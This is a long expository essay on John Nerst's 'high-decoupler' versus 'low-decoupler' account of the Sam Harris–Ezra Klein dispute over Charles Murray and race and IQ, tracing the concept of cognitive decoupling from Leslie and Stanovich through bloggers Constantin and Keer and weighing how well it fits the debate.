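# John Nerst's Analysis of the Harris–Klein Controversy

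## The dispute between Sam Harris and Ezra Klein

The American commentators Sam Harris and Ezra Klein had been quarrelling about the social scientist Charles Murray for about a year when the blogger John Nerst published "A Deep Dive into the Harris-Klein Controversy" in late April 2018. In this long post, Nerst traced much of the quarrel to a difference between "high-decouplers", who judge a claim apart from its associations, history and likely uses, and "low-decouplers", who treat those things as part of the claim.

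Harris trained in philosophy and neuroscience, became famous for the atheist book *The End of Faith*, and hosts the podcast *Making Sense*, called *Waking Up* at the time. Klein is a political journalist who left *The Washington Post* to help found Vox, a news and commentary site, and was its editor-in-chief when the dispute began. Murray, a conservative who has spent his career at think tanks, wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994) with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. The book is about IQ and how much it shapes people's lives in the United States, and is notorious mostly for what it says about race.

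In *Ezra Klein*, a post on his website, Harris (2018) listed what he took to be the book's most provocative claims. These were that general intelligence is a valid concept, that IQ tests measure it fairly well, that a person's score predicts much about success in life, and that average scores differ between populations. He also included the claim that nobody knows how far genes account for differences in IQ, but that it seems safe to say both genes and environment play a part. Harris held that none of this was scientifically controversial in 1994 and that Murray's reputation had suffered because he said it.

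### The podcast and the reply in Vox

In March 2017, students at Middlebury College in Vermont shouted Murray down at a lecture, and the professor hosting him suffered a neck injury and a concussion in the confrontation outside. Harris had avoided Murray until then, but later wrote that he now felt "a moral imperative to provide him some cover". In April 2017 he released a friendly conversation with Murray, more than two hours long, titled "Forbidden Knowledge". He told listeners that almost nothing in psychology had more evidence behind it than the claims they were about to hear.

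On 18 May, Vox published a reply, *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ* (2017), by Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett, three academic psychologists who work on intelligence and behaviour genetics. They summarised Murray's reasoning in five steps: IQ tests measure something real; differences between individuals are moderately heritable; racial groups differ in their average scores; research on genetic ancestry has borne out the familiar racial categories; and so it is natural to suppose that the group differences are partly genetic too. They thought Murray slanted each of the first four steps, though they found none of them completely wrong, and they rejected the fifth.

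Much of the case made by Turkheimer and colleagues depends on what heritability means. A trait is heritable if people who are more alike genetically are also more alike in that trait. By this standard, nearly every human difference is heritable to some degree, including political views and television habits. High heritability does not make a trait hard to change. Height is 80 to 90 percent heritable, yet the average height of 11-year-old boys in Japan rose by more than five inches over fifty years. Average American IQ scores rose 18 points between 1948 and 2002, part of a worldwide rise called the Flynn effect, and adoption from a poor family into a better-off one is associated with a gain of 12 to 18 points. Turkheimer and colleagues also corrected Murray's figure of 15 points for the IQ gap between black and white Americans, saying it had narrowed to nearer 10, roughly half the national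 gain since 1948.

They also objected to how Murray framed the question. They wrote that people on Murray's side claim at least some of the gap is genetic and then challenge opponents to show that none of it is, knowing that science cannot prove an absolute negative. They themselves saw "no reason at all" at present to think genes explain any significant part of the gap.

The article turned to morals only after this. It said that the idea that racial groups differ in behaviour because of their genes has "a horrific recent history", and that the burden was on Murray and Harris to explain how their version differed from the ones that had justified great harm. It criticised Harris for dropping his usual scepticism. It also defended Murray's right to speak and said that liberals were wrong to try to silence him.

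How the quarrel began bears on Nerst's explanation. It started with an article whose longest part is an argument about heritability, test scores and adoption studies. Harris's first opponents took up the claim he wanted to discuss, judged it on its own, and said it was false. Quillette's *In-Groups, Out-Groups, and the IDW* (2018), which drew on Nerst's post, instead summed up the dispute as being about whether the racial IQ gap is a matter of science or of politics.

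### What the research can support

Turkheimer and his two colleagues believed that most behavioural scientists shared their views, but granted that some well-informed ones stood closer to Murray. Turkheimer explained the source of the disagreement in a follow-up, *Origin of race differences in intelligence is not a scientific question*. For differences between individuals, he writes, researchers have a theory that lets them estimate heritability from data. It predicts that identical twins will resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and that adopted children's scores will correlate with those of their biological parents. Those who argue for a genetic component in group differences offer no comparable percentages. Nor can they use the figure for individuals, because a trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups while the gap between the groups comes entirely from their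 circumstances. DNA studies have not supplied an estimate either. By 2017 they had found hundreds of genetic variants linked to intelligence, each with a tiny effect, which together predicted only a small fraction of a person's score. Such studies have since grown much larger, but most of their participants have European ancestry, the resulting scores predict less well in other populations, and a difference in average score between two populations does not separate genes from environment. A genetic contribution to the gap therefore remains a conjecture with no accepted estimate, while researchers have measured the effects of several environmental influences on IQ.

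### The emails

Harris was furious and publicly challenged Klein to come on the podcast. The two then wrote to each other for about ten days in May 2017, and the exchange stayed private until the following March. Klein began by saying that he had neither commissioned nor edited the article but, as a regular listener, thought it fair. He conceded one error, which was that readers could take the article to say Harris had never raised the Flynn effect, when he had. Vox revised the passage. Klein kept suggesting that Harris invite Nisbett or another of the psychologists instead, since Klein was no expert on IQ.

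Harris denied that he or Murray had ruled out the environment as a cause of the gap. He understood Murray's strongest claim to be that the gap is very unlikely to be 100 percent environmental. Harris argued that if everyone's environment were equal, any remaining differences would be genetic, and that it would be "a miracle" if two genetically distinct populations had exactly the same average on any heritable trait. Klein accepted the point about equal environments but thought it supported his side, because environments in the United States are so far from equal.

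Harris's argument is weaker than he thought. It makes exact equality improbable, but it gives no evidence about how large a genetic difference would be or which group it would favour. It therefore does not justify inferring that an observed gap has a genetic cause.

Harris's second argument was more empirical. If the Flynn effect explained the gap, he wrote, the children of black families who had been upper middle class for two or three generations should have caught up with their white peers, and as far as he knew they had not. Klein answered that black families earning $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods with the same income profile as those of white families earning $30,000, so comparing families with the same income does not control for their surroundings. This part of the exchange, which lasted a few paragraphs, was an ordinary and fairly good argument about evidence.

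Harris wanted to talk about an atmosphere in which, as he saw it, sane people attack anyone who reports unwelcome data. Most of the correspondence was therefore not about the science, which he did not want to debate because he regarded the points he had called settled as settled. Klein wrote that they were discussing two questions, the quality of Murray's science and whether Vox had defamed anybody, and that part of the confusion came from each of them attending to a different one. He also suspected that Murray's view had a strong and a weak version, and that the podcast stressed the strong one while the view's defenders fell back on the weak one when challenged. Harris replied that there was a real version and a fictional one.

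The emails then became more hostile. Harris pointed out that the article's headline used the phrase "junk science" and that its subtitle described him as falling for it. He also argued that "pseudoscientific racialist speculation", a phrase in the closing paragraphs, could only refer to his conversation. Klein read those paragraphs as distinguishing a mainstream version of Murray's view from a racialist one, and said he did not associate Harris with the racialist version. Harris repeatedly asked why Vox would not print a rebuttal by Richard Haier, a psychologist who studies intelligence and whom Harris considered far closer to the mainstream than Nisbett. Klein said he had passed it to the section's editor, who was under no obligation to run it. At the end of May Harris withdrew the podcast invitation and warned that he would publish the emails if Klein publicly blamed him for that.

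The scientific argument continued for a while without Harris and Klein. Quillette published Haier's rebuttal, *No Voice at Vox* (2017), on 11 June. After Vox ran a second article by the three psychologists, Quillette (2017) published another reply that Vox had turned down.

### Klein's article and the debate

According to Kazez (2018), in *The Return of the Race Debate*, an opinion piece in *The New York Times* by the Harvard geneticist David Reich revived the quarrel. Harris criticised Klein on Twitter, and on 27 March 2018 Klein responded in Vox with "Sam Harris, Charles Murray, and the allure of race science". Equitable Growth, an economics research centre, reposted long extracts from it the same day.

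This article made Klein look like what Nerst calls a low-decoupler. "You cannot discuss this topic without discussing its toxic past," Klein wrote. The idea that black Americans are by nature less intelligent was not forbidden, he argued, and was perhaps the most influential explanation of racial inequality in American history. He quoted Jefferson Davis, the Confederate leader, and a 1957 column in which William F. Buckley, the founder of *National Review*, defended white rule in the South on the ground that whites were "the advanced race". Klein therefore considered it common, not brave, for two white men to spend hours on the subject. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The context is conflict*, he noted that a transcript of the podcast ran to more than 20,000 words and that, unless he had missed them, the words "slave", "slavery" and "segregation" never came up.

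Klein also disputed Harris's picture of Murray as a cautious scholar whom a mob had ruined. Klein said Murray had courted racial controversy for decades and still held a senior post at a respected think tank and wrote for national newspapers. In a passage that Quillette quotes, Klein ties the claims about race to Murray's plan to replace the government's social programmes with a basic income that Klein considered regressive. On this reasoning, if inequality comes from inborn deficiency, the country owes less to those at the bottom, so an argument about genes has political consequences whatever the person making it intends.

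Yet the article also made factual claims. Klein wrote that research shows measurable damage to IQ from the violence and discrimination inflicted on black Americans, and that the gap had already closed substantially. He said he would have had no quarrel with a conversation that reported the gap, allowed that genetics might some day reveal group differences, and then cautioned that nobody knows anything yet. Harris would probably have said that his conversation with Murray fit this description, so the two men disagreed partly about what the recording contained. When the debate came out, the notes to Klein's edition, Vox's *The Sam Harris Debate* (2018), said that Harris and Murray had called African-Americans "intrinsically and immutably less intelligent" for reasons both genetic and environmental. In his emails, Harris denied that either he or Murray had set the environment aside.

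Harris published the emails, as he had threatened, on the day Klein's article appeared. In a note added the next day, he admitted that this seemed to have backfired, since many readers had taken Klein's politeness for honesty and could not see why Harris was so angry. He said that he had no interest in racial differences and had only wanted to correct an injustice, and he complained that anything he said about them, however careful, would make him seem interested. Two days later, after 76 percent of some 24,000 voters in a Twitter poll asked for the debate, he agreed to hold it.

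Harris gave his side in an episode on 3 April 2018. The debate came out on both men's podcasts on 9 April, and Harris called his edition *Identity & Honesty* (2018). Listeners disagreed even about its tone. The Federalist's *Sam Harris And Ezra Klein Finally Discuss Human Intelligence Without Calling Names* (2018) found both men restrained and respectful, while *The context is conflict* described two hours of name-calling that was painful and valuable, like a root canal.

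Harris and Klein differed little on the practical questions. Klein called Murray "a lovely guy interpersonally" who should be free to speak, and Harris said he was not advocating Murray's social policies. Quillette observed that neither would commit to a position on the genetic question and that each deferred to his own experts. They argued mainly about Murray's purposes and each other's motives, including whether Harris was thinking tribally without knowing it. *A truly rational conversation not contaminated by identity politics*, a blog post, reproduces part of the transcript in which Klein reminded Harris that Murray's first book argued for abolishing the welfare state, and said Harris was quick to spot confirmation bias in everyone except himself and his allies.

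### What they said afterwards

On 10 April 2018, Harris added a last note to the page with the emails. It linked to his two new episodes, which he said he hoped would put the matter behind him.

Klein discussed the dispute more readily. In The Politic's *An Interview with Ezra Klein, Editor-at-Large and Founder of Vox*, he repeated that Harris should have had the discussion with the scientists and had not wanted to. He said that he and Harris disagreed on some of the underlying IQ questions, but that his interest was in a new political current that defined itself against political correctness and presented arguments like Murray's as brave defences of free inquiry. He wanted to show identity politics at work in someone who did not recognise it as such, and he came away thinking that he understood it a little better.

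## Cognitive decoupling in psychology and how bloggers took it up

Nerst found the idea of cognitive decoupling in a post by the blogger Lucy Keer. Keer got it from another blogger, Sarah Constantin, who got it from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Stanovich had borrowed it from a theory about how small children play. He used the term for something people do whenever they reason about an imagined situation, but by the time Nerst came across it, it described a kind of person.

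### Pretending that a banana is a telephone

In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) asked why pretending doesn't confuse young children about what things are. Children start to pretend at roughly 18 to 24 months, when they are still learning this. Suppose a child talks into a banana as if it were a telephone. If she linked her idea of a telephone to the banana in the same way as to real telephones, the idea would come to cover bananas too, and her ideas would get more muddled the more she played. She would even lose the ability to pretend, because for her the banana would now be a telephone. Leslie called this problem representational abuse.

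His solution was that the mind works on a copy of a belief. The child sees the banana and forms an ordinary belief about it, which Leslie called a primary representation. She then copies that belief and, in effect, puts the copy inside quotation marks. People can quote a sentence without committing themselves to what it assumes. For example, anyone can report that John said "The king of France is bald" without implying that France has a king. Inside the quotation marks, the child can change "this is a banana" to "this banana is a telephone", while her original belief stays the same and still guides what she does with bananas. Leslie described the copy as decoupled from its normal inputs and outputs.

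The copy is still connected to the world, because the child is pretending about this particular banana and uses what she already knows as she plays. In another of Leslie's examples, a child pretends that an empty cup contains tea, turns it over and pretends that the table is wet, which takes ordinary knowledge of liquids. Decoupling in this first sense separates pretence from belief without removing context.

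Leslie also thought that the same mechanism lets children recognise pretending in other people. Psychologists and philosophers then debated at length whether pretending and recognising it in others both depend on a single inborn concept of pretending (Friedman and Leslie, 2007). Stanovich's theory requires only the copying part of Leslie's account.

### Stanovich's account of deliberate thought

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic Type 1 processing from slow, deliberate Type 2 processing, and over the years they added many other contrasts, such as unconscious versus conscious and associative versus rule-based. Evans and Stanovich (2013) cut this list down in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. On their account, Type 1 processing runs by itself once triggered and does not need working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Type 2 processing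 needs working memory and involves cognitive decoupling. The other contrasts, including speed, only tend to accompany the distinction.

Hypothetical thinking requires decoupling. To work out what would happen if she quit her job, a person builds a temporary model of the world and tries out the action in it, and she must not confuse the model with her actual situation. In an interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich says that keeping the two apart is hard work, and suggests that evolution kept it hard because this limited the time our ancestors spent "unhooked" from the world. He also conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, meaning skill at unfamiliar problems, mainly measure the ability to sustain this separation.

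Older lists described Type 1 thinking as contextualized and Type 2 thinking as abstract, a contrast that matters for the later history. Evans and Stanovich treat it as only a correlation. They repeat Evans's earlier verdict that it is a fallacy to treat it as the real divide, since people can also reason deliberately with concrete rules tied to a context. So someone who thinks hard about how listeners will take a remark, and what they might then do, is decoupling in the technical sense, as Klein was when he argued that a belief in inborn inequality would weaken the case for social programmes.

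Stanovich had already divided deliberate thought into two parts in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), which he calls the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to keep a simulation going without letting it mix with one's beliefs. The reflective mind is the tendency to notice that an automatic answer needs checking, interrupt it, and start the simulation. Intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind but require little of the reflective mind, because their instructions usually make clear how to read each problem and the items seldom include a tempting wrong answer.

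In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Baron. In it, everyone in North America takes a pill at bedtime and wakes up with room for one more item in working memory. Stanovich expects that people would keep using the same useless medical treatments and making the same bad financial decisions, only faster.

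### Roses, mice and a baseball bat

Keer (2019), in *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones*, illustrates what decoupling does in a test with this argument: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. Most university students judge it valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is invalid because its premises allow for non-living things that need water, such as steam engines.

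Almost nobody accepts a second argument, that all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, and therefore mice are insects. Yet it has the same form as the argument about roses: all A are B, C is B, therefore C is A. The only difference is that people know roses are alive and know mice are not insects, so the conclusion about roses looks right before anyone has checked the logic. To judge the rose argument correctly, a student has to imagine a world about which she knows only the two premises, and keep her knowledge of roses out of it.

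The student has to keep her beliefs from affecting the exercise, while Leslie's child has the opposite task of keeping the game from changing what she believes. Stanovich reasonably treats both as decoupling, but this means that someone can be good at one kind and poor at the other.

In another test item, the distraction is an obvious wrong answer rather than background knowledge. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. This is one of three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a common measure of whether people check their first answer.

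Context can also help. In the Wason selection task, people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has an even number on one face, it is red on the other". They do much better when the rule is about something familiar, such as eating tripe and getting sick. The psychologists' interest in decoupling comes from problems they chose because the familiar content is missing or misleading.

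### Constantin's literature review

Constantin wanted to know whether some people are consistently less biased than others, and drew heavily on Stanovich's research. In one of her main sources, published in 2011, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Stanovich gave people 15 problems from the literature on cognitive biases. The average score was just under seven, and scores correlated at 0.49 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an older study by Stanovich and West, four kinds of reasoning task correlated with one another at between 0.2 and 0.4, and performance on them correlated at 0.53 with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Constantin concluded that a minority of people, though not a tiny one, are consistently less biased than others.

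*The cognitive decoupling elite* (Keer, 2018) quotes her description of cognitive decoupling as the ability to "block out context and experiential knowledge and just follow formal rules". This fairly describes what the rose problem demands, but as a general definition it brings back the contrast between contextualized and abstract thinking that Evans and Stanovich had demoted.

Constantin then speculated that there might be a "cognitive decoupling elite" of smart people who are good at probability and at avoiding the biases to which intelligent people are less prone. She guessed that they would more often be male, have studied mathematics, lean utilitarian in ethics, and think in a style influenced by economics and analytic philosophy. She thought they would be as prone as anyone else to dogmatism and to anchoring, where a number someone has happened to see pulls their estimate towards it.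 She expected only those who were also willing to question their own beliefs to stand out at predicting events.

Stanovich's later figures support part of this. In the interview, he puts the correlation between cognitive ability and avoiding belief bias in syllogisms, the error in the rose problem, at 0.45 to 0.55. For avoiding anchoring, it is 0.25 to 0.35. Clever people therefore have a modest advantage in avoiding anchoring, and Constantin was somewhat too pessimistic about it. The evidence on myside bias better supports her warning about dogmatism.

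The idea of a single elite is less well supported. Stanovich's group later built a test of rationality with 20 components, and he does not believe one underlying trait produces the results. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers measure by adding up events such as divorce and job loss, even though losing a job does not mean a divorce will follow. He once combined the components into a total score, which he calls one of his greatest regrets. His interviewer disagrees, having found a general factor of rationality that correlates very strongly with general intelligence. A total score on many problems can predict other things well, as the 0.49 suggests, but that does not show that one ability underlies performance on all the problems.

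### Keer's post

Keer published her post on 8 April 2018, the day before the Harris–Klein debate came out, and did not mention either man in it. She called the post speculation piled on speculation, and took it "as given for now" that people differ in cognitive decoupling. She thought it very plausible that Constantin's elite was "a distinct personality cluster".

Keer herself was interested in what decoupling feels like. She has a mathematics degree and a doctorate in physics and was working as a programmer, yet she finds it difficult and unpleasant to reason step by step with symbols stripped of their context. She found this feeling described in Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*. The narrator, Esther, loves the leaf shapes, bread mould and words like "carotene" in botany, but is sickened by a physics class that shrinks everything into letters and numbers. Keer described people at Esther's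 end of the range as sensitive antennas for their surroundings, and expected them to be good at picking up tone and unspoken cues.

Esther gets a straight A in physics and would presumably do well on Stanovich's tests, yet Keer places her at the opposite end from the decouplers. Keer's post therefore changed the subject from whether people can decouple to whether they find it natural, and Nerst's distinction depends on that change.

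Nerst commented on Keer's post the day it appeared. He wrote that he, from the other side, was irritated by people whose thoughts seem to jump by "vague historical, emotional or etymological associations" rather than by logic or causality, and that the difference matters a lot for communication style. Keer replied that an early draft had applied the idea to an online argument about science and the humanities, but she had cut the example as a distraction. About three weeks later, Nerst applied the idea to Harris and Klein.

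Another commenter, nostalgebraist, reasonably objected that formal rules, like the rules of chess, determine which moves are legal but not which are worth making. Even mathematicians rely on mental pictures and stock examples to choose, so it is hard to say what purely decoupled thinking would be. In the newsletter *April 2018*, Keer (2018) agreed that her idea was somewhat confused. She suggested that people who are good at logic may have intuitions for it that she lacks, and that their thinking may only look decoupled to her. If she is right, calling someone a decoupler may reflect the observer's own intuitions as much as the other person's thinking.

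In the same newsletter she wrote that she had "probably done some violence to Stanovich's meaning", having read only a little of his work. In her 2019 post she admitted that she had taken the term from Constantin, liked the sound of it, and started using it, imagining that it came from physics. When she read Stanovich and Leslie, she decided that the bloggers had not drifted too far from the original meaning. But she noticed that Leslie and Stanovich write about keeping one explicit belief apart from another, while Nerst writes more broadly about separating an idea from everything that surrounds it.

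### From solving puzzles to arguing in public

That difference is larger than Keer acknowledges. The rose problem asks only about validity, which does not depend on whether roses are in fact alive, so it is easy to identify the irrelevant belief that has to be set aside. In a public argument, people disagree about what is irrelevant. Klein brought up the history of claims about race and intelligence because he held that it belonged to the subject, not because he failed to set it aside. A syllogism test could not show whether he was right.

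The tests also measure what people can do when asked, whereas Nerst needs a claim about what they do, and want others to do, when nobody has set them a problem. In their emails, Klein readily accepted Harris's hypothetical about equal environments and then argued that it helped his own side. Evans and Stanovich use the term "modes of processing" for styles of deliberate thought that vary along a continuum, and say that researchers often assess them with questionnaires about thinking dispositions. A high-decoupler in Nerst's sense would have to be someone with a particular style. But the correlations that Constantin collected come mostly from problems with right answers, and none of those problems involves a dispute with an opponent. The correlations therefore cannot show that a taste for judging claims in isolation is a stable trait, or that it predicts how anyone argues.

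Keer's 2019 post relays the writer David Chapman's objection that if toddlers playing pretend with a banana can already decouple, decoupling cannot be what separates rational adults from irrational ones. Stanovich can reply that his theory is about how well people sustain decoupling under load, and a toddler's game is a light load. This reply does not help Nerst much, because considering a claim about average test scores apart from its political uses is also a fairly light load. If Harris or Klein, both professional commentators, declines to do it, lack of capacity is an unlikely reason.

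The evidence on myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments in favour of what one already believes, is worse for the idea that decouplers argue more fairly. In the interview Stanovich says that it is "totally uncorrelated with intelligence". It also depends more on the belief at stake than on the person, so someone who shows a lot of it on one topic may show little on another. If intelligence tests measure the capacity for decoupling, as he conjectures, that capacity gives little protection against myside bias in the arguments people care about most. Thinking harder need not help either. In a doctoral thesis on when people start to think analytically, Pennycook proposes that a person who notices a conflict between two intuitive answers may decouple, rejecting the first answer that came to mind, or may rationalize, looking for reasons to keep it.

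Psychologists also disagree about the two-process theory itself. De Neys, a psychologist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues that popular versions of the theory wrongly assume that some answers can come only from deliberation and never from intuition. He calls this mistake exclusivity and thinks it also undermines their accounts of how people switch between the two kinds of thinking. Stanovich accepts part of the point. He says in the interview that critics often attack a crude version of the theory that its authors have abandoned, but he praises De Neys's research and agrees that people can practise logical rules until they apply them automatically. A logic teacher may therefore reject the rose argument at a glance, without effortful decoupling.

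This supports the bloggers' account more than it undermines it, since it suggests that separating a claim from its context can become a trained reflex. Stanovich made a related suggestion in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, published on 25 April 2018, within days of Nerst's post. He argued that schooling and science have spread "decontextualizing thinking styles" through the population and made decoupling feel less unnatural. On that view, a philosopher or scientist could well come to expect decoupling from everyone and be baffled by people with different training. This argument is the best support in Stanovich's work for Nerst's use of the term.

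In the same article, Stanovich warns against using such differences to explain politics. He holds that political division is "by definition" a conflict of values, and that it is itself myside bias to think the other side would agree if it reasoned better. His definition does not fully fit the dispute between Harris and Klein, who also disagreed about evidence and about what had been said on a podcast. But his argument is still a reason not to treat either man's position as a failure to think clearly.

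## What Nerst argued and how well it fits Harris and Klein

Nerst argues that Harris and Klein each followed habits that work well in their own professions, and that each mistook the other's habits for a personal fault. This explanation does not require either man to be thinking badly.

Nerst is a Swedish data scientist who writes the blog *Everything Studies*. He used to read many arguments on internet forums, and became familiar with the ways people misunderstood one another, sometimes on purpose. He named the study of disagreement "erisology", after Eris, the Greek goddess of discord. In an interview with Jarvis (2021), *Erisology with John Nerst*, he said that philosophy, rhetoric, sociology and psychology each cover part of the subject, but that no word existed for an understanding of disagreement as a whole. He wanted erisology to be a school subject and to have its own section in bookshops.

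In 2019, *The Atlantic* profiled Nerst under a headline about a "new science". The re:verb podcast episode *The New Science of Arguing about Argument Theory* then objected that rhetoric, philosophy and argumentation theory had been studying these questions for millennia. That is a fair objection to the headline, but Nerst claimed much less, at least by 2021, when he told Jarvis that strictly speaking erisology was "not anything at all", only a word he had made up.

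### How each side misreads the other

Nerst wrote that high-decouplers isolate ideas from each other and from their surroundings. They do this with a disclaimer, such as "by X I don't mean Y", and then expect everyone to discuss X alone. The journalist Tom Chivers later summarised the idea in a passage reproduced by Why Evolution Is True's *Tom Chivers has a theory about the latest Dawkins kerfuffle* (2020). Chivers explains that after such a disclaimer, someone can say "if we accept that IQ is heritable, then" and follow the implications without endorsing them.

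Chivers calls the disclaimer a magic ritual, a phrase that the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Decoupling, contextualising and rationality* (2022) also credits to Nerst. In the Centre's example, from moral philosophy, a speaker says that of course nobody should kill healthy people for their organs, then considers what might be said for a lottery that did so. Philosophers often do this, and their colleagues rarely suspect that they intend to kill anyone.

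The ritual does not work on low-decouplers. When they hear X they still hear Y, because they think an idea's implications and associations are part of what it means to put it forward. In their view, anyone who voices an idea must answer for its past and for what may follow from it. Nerst's friend sus, who introduced his work to an internet forum, quotes his summary of this view: "Ideas come with history, and some of them with debt." The psychologists who wrote for Vox took a similar position when they asked Murray and Harris to answer for the idea's past.

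Nerst traced these habits to people's work. Scientists have to isolate variables and turn loose claims into precise hypotheses, so people who are good at decoupling do well in science, engineering and analytic philosophy, and learn to take the practice for granted. He put literary and artistic intellectuals at the opposite end from scientists. Novelists and poets, but also journalists, politicians and public relations people, rely on allusion and on words with several meanings, so they would be bad at their jobs if they ignored what a phrase brings to mind. Harris, who trained in philosophy and neuroscience, belongs to the first group, and Klein, a journalist, belongs to the second.

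To a low-decoupler, someone who can calmly set aside an idea's threatening implications seems to lack empathy for the people they threaten. Someone who insists that those implications can't be set aside seems biased and unable to think straight to a high-decoupler. Nerst wrote that this was what Harris meant by calling Klein biased.

Klein's side of the debate matches this description closely. In a passage quoted in *Context windows*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he told Harris that Harris had "a deep empathy for Charles Murray's side of this conversation" and less for the people whom such claims describe as less intelligent. The match does not test the theory, though, because Nerst published weeks after the debate came out.

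The explanation is also charitable. Todd Nief, who interviewed Nerst for a podcast, presents it as a way to understand how smart people with good intentions can talk past each other endlessly. It assumes that Harris and Klein both had good intentions, though each doubted the other's at some point.

### Science or politics

According to Quillette, Nerst thought Harris and Klein were really disagreeing about whether the racial IQ gap is a matter of science or of politics. They differed over Murray's work in the same way. Harris saw him as a scientist who had been punished for his findings. In the part of the debate reproduced in *A truly rational conversation not contaminated by identity politics*, Klein described him as a man employed by conservative think tanks whose "whole life's work is about breaking down social policy".

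Murray has both interpreted data and campaigned for policies, and which role matters depends on the question. His views on welfare are almost no help in judging whether genes contribute to the gap, but they are more relevant to why he keeps returning to the subject and what a popular podcast supports when it presents him as a wronged scholar. Harris and Klein moved between these questions, sometimes without noticing, and this part of Nerst's analysis seems right to methodical readers of either side.

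The decoupling section was also only a small part of the post. *The context is conflict* describes a many-layered essay that examines the disagreement in detail and treats it as a clash between two readings of IQ science and two political positions, as well as two ways of thinking. Nerst told Jarvis that after finishing the piece, he added the decoupling section at the end as "an afterthought" because he had just read Keer's post.

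Two of his other ideas explain the quarrel at least as well. One is the "signal and corrective" model, which he discussed alongside decoupling in *Erisology, the study of disagreement*, a 2019 interview on the podcast Rationally Speaking. A person's signal is the main point they want to get across, and their corrective is the qualification they would add if pressed. In a passage that sus quotes, Nerst says that people who meet someone with the opposite signal push their own harder and drop the corrective, even though the other person would agree with it. People who accept the same facts can therefore go on arguing.

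Harris's signal was that honest people get smeared for reporting data, and Klein's was that claims of black inferiority have long been used to excuse injustice. Each accepted much of the other's point as a corrective, Harris on the role of environment and Klein on free speech, but this made little difference to their argument.

The other idea, as Nerst told Jarvis, is that most statements are more ambiguous than people think, and that listeners settle on whichever reading helps their own side. If they dislike a speaker, they find a reading that is wrong and unreasonable, and then believe they dislike the speaker for being wrong and unreasonable. He credits much of this to *The Elephant in the Brain*, by Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler, which persuaded him that the unconscious mind is capable of sophisticated social strategy. Listeners reach the convenient reading before conscious thought begins,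 so the resulting misrepresentation is neither deliberate nor quite accidental. One of his readers compared this to the way chess experts no longer even see bad moves.

In the emails, Harris and Klein argued over whether the Vox article had called Harris's podcast "racialist". Each man's reading of the article suited him, and Harris concluded that Klein was being dishonest. Two high-decouplers could have had the same argument.

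### The exchange about tribal thinking

In the best-known moment of the debate, Klein said that Harris kept accusing everyone else of thinking tribally without realising that he did it too. Harris answered, "I know I'm not thinking tribally", and Klein replied, "Well, that is our disagreement." Klein then reminded Harris that he had said he saw what happened to himself in what happened to Murray. Harris said this was not tribalism but the experience of "talking about ideas in public". Klein answered that everyone, himself included, has many identities, any of which can bias them. He thought the most important one here was Harris's sense of being someone whom "politically correct mobs" treat unfairly.

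At another point Harris asked Klein twice what bias he was supposed to have. Klein said he was not accusing Harris of racism, but he thought Harris found it hard to assume good faith in anyone who disagreed with him on a subject Harris regarded as identity politics. As evidence Klein quoted Harris's introduction to an earlier interview with the economist Glenn Loury, in which Harris said he had looked for an African American intellectual he could trust to have a rational conversation not "contaminated by identity politics".

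According to Nerst, Harris believes that a person can set their identity aside and judge an argument on its merits, while Klein believes that nobody can. Quillette (2018), in a second article on the debate, described the disagreement in much the same way. It compared the debate with one in Toronto a few weeks later, where the psychologist Jordan Peterson wanted the speakers to argue as individuals and his opponent, Michael Eric Dyson, would not accept that.

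But Klein's position was milder. He said the question was which identities dominate, and how he could counterbalance them as he gathered and judged information. A scientist could say the same about experimenter bias. Klein wanted the same separation that high-decouplers want, and doubted only that Harris could know he had achieved it. Stanovich's finding that intelligence gives no protection against myside bias supports Klein.

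Harris's reply is also odd for a high-decoupler. Someone who judges claims separately from the people who make them would naturally answer a charge of bias by saying that the charge may be true but doesn't matter. Harris defended himself instead. By then the subject had shifted from a claim about IQ to his own character, and it is hard to consider claims about oneself impersonally.

In fairness to Harris, "tribal" had more than one meaning in the debate. A reader who commented on an essay by Robert Wright, discussed below, pointed out that Harris has said he is as prone to bias as anyone. On this reading, Harris was denying only that his views came from belonging to a group. Wright (2018), in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Perfectly Rational Thought*, also gives a fuller version of Harris's answer, which ended "in this respect". That is a narrower claim than saying he never thinks tribally,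 though still a very confident one.

### History as evidence

On Nerst's theory, Klein's objection that the podcast never mentioned slavery or segregation was a low-decoupler's complaint about an idea's associations. Yet slavery and segregation are also possible causes of the gap, because they shaped where black Americans live, which schools they attend and how much wealth their families have. Anyone estimating what genes contribute has to account for those causes, so leaving them out would be a scientific error whatever one's style of thinking.

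*The context is conflict* shows how easily the distinction can hide this. It quotes several sentences from Klein's article as examples of contextualizing, including the claim that international evidence suggests oppression and discrimination lower a group's IQ. This claim is causal, and it is true or false regardless of who makes it. One reader commented that context of this kind is "additional relevant data", and gave the example of lead poisoning, which does particular harm during pregnancy and so could explain some differences that persist in adopted children. Two others treated history as evidence, arguing over whether the achievements of Ashkenazi Jews under persecution counted against Klein's claim, or whether that persecution was too unlike slavery for the comparison to work.

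Nerst's description of science strengthens the objection. Scientists isolate a variable by holding the others constant or measuring them, not by leaving them out. Wright points out that Harris's argument about upper-middle-class black families treats equal income as an equal environment, when black and white families with the same income may still differ in schools, neighbourhood safety and parental education. When Klein, the supposed low-decoupler, replied by bringing up neighbourhoods, he was trying to isolate the variable properly, as Nerst says scientists do.

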